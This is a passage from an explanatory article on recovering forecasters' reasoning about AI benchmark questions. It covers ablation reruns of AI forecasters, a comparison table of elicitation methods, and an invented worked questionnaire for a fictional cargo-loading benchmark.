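Developers can test this by running the same system again with one piece of evidence removed. This wouldn't work with people, who remember their earlier answers. For a benchmark question, an organiser could run the system 20 times with the full evidence and 20 times without the current record, then do the same for the crowd's forecast and for news of a new model. If removing the crowd's forecast moves the median from 60% to 45%, while removing the news changes nothing, the crowd's forecast mattered more, regardless of the explanation the system gave. Several runs are necessary because answers vary between runs. At the price Alexander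 paid, 40 runs would cost $320.

Schröder and colleagues ran forecasts with and without web search, a broader test than removing a single fact. Search lowered the average squared penalty by only 0.023. But removing a whole source of information can't show which fact mattered, and removing one fact can mislead too. If two articles report the same record, deleting either one may not change the forecast, even though deleting both would. A model may also have learned the fact in training, where the organiser can't remove it.

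These tests show only why the AI made its forecast, and that forecast may be poor on benchmark questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. The researchers Scott Alexander spoke to said that telling a system to assume fast progress doesn't help, because the system raises every AI-related estimate without working out the implications. AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier, so their statements about what would change a forecast may be less reliable than the forecast.

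### A short questionnaire

| Method | What it recovers | Main cost | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text box | Points the organiser didn't expect | Reading time | Vague answers, nothing about the range |
| Prize for write-ups | Detailed arguments and sources | Prize money and judging | Few entrants, one-sided cases |
| Interview or thinking aloud | Steps, their order, abandoned ideas | Perhaps an hour a person, plus transcription | Later accounts may be reconstructions |
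| Delphi | Defences of unusual forecasts, and replies | Four questionnaires | People in the middle explain nothing |
| IDEA | Different readings and models of the question | Weeks of work and a facilitator | Slow, and suits small groups |
| Splitting into drivers | The size and odds of each cause | More work for each forecaster | Missing causes, linked probabilities |
| Conditional questions | News that would change the forecast | Several extra forecasts | Dramatic but unlikely events |
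| Rerunning an AI forecaster | The effect of each piece of evidence | About $8 a run | Duplicate evidence, knowledge from training |

An organiser with hundreds of volunteers can't interview them all, but a few specific questions can recover part of what slower methods would. For example, an invented benchmark called Harbour has 400 tasks about loading cargo ships, and forecasters must predict the best score on 31 December 2027. Only tasks that a system completes on its first attempt count, and the resolver will read the answer from the maintainers' public list. An invented forecaster, Ines, answers in January 2027.

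| Item | Ines's answer |
|---|---|
| What is the best score today, and where did you find it? | 42%, from the maintainers' list |
| What score has a 10% chance of being too high? What score has a 10% chance of being too low? Which is the result equally likely to exceed or fall short of? | 50%, 75% and 60% |
| What is the main cause of the change you expect, and how many points does it add? | Developers are training models to plan. About 12 of the 18 points. |
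| What news by the end of June would raise your middle figure by ten points? What would lower it by ten? | Up if a system passes 55%. Down if nobody has passed 45%. |
| Suppose the result is above your range. What happened? What if it is below? | Above: a company trained a model specially for Harbour. Below: companies lost interest in the test. |
| In your own words, what will the resolver count? | The best score any system has reached, with as many tries as it needs |

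The percentile question is worded clumsily, as such questions usually are. The score with a 10% chance of being too high is the 10th percentile, because the result has a 10% chance of falling below it. Before the survey opens, the organiser should have two outsiders read the questions, as Hemming and colleagues recommend, and let forecasters practise by predicting something like tomorrow's temperature.

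Asking for the starting score lets the organiser catch outdated or ineligible records. If Ines had written 35%, the organiser could have shown her the correct figure and asked whether she wanted to revise. The organiser should let her look up the record before showing it to her.

The three percentiles keep readers from mistaking agreement between forecasters for confidence. Asking for the low and high percentiles before the middle one follows the IDEA protocol. The percentiles won't show that a forecast has two peaks, so a forecaster like Omar has to describe his two outcomes in the later answers.

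Asking forecasters for the main driver of their forecast shows when they agree on a number for different reasons, and when a number has little reasoning behind it. "It's a hard test", for example, doesn't account for 18 points. If many forecasters name the same cause, their agreement is weaker evidence. Once the result is out, someone can check whether training on planning added about 12 points, as Ines predicted, and she may find that she was right about the total but wrong about the cause.

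The item about news helps identify medians that are too high or too low. If Ines can think of likely news that would raise her forecast, and only unlikely news that would lower it by as much, she should probably raise it now. Her answer also lets the organiser check whether she knows what drives her forecast. If she said that a system passing 55% in May would change her forecast, but she stays at 60% when that happens, she was mistaken.

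Asking what could put the result outside the range exposes overconfidence. Ines named special training for Harbour, so she should ask herself how likely a company is to do it and push the score past 75%. If she thinks the chance is one in four, her upper figure is too low. If she answers "nothing I can think of", the organiser can tell that she hasn't considered the ends of her range.

The restatement catches misreadings such as Ines's. She is counting systems that take several tries at each task, but the rules count only first attempts, so all her figures may be too high. None of her other answers reveals the mistake. The organiser should put the restatement last, so that it records the reading she used while forecasting, then show her the rule again and let her change her numbers. Keeping both versions would show how many points the misreading shifted her figures.
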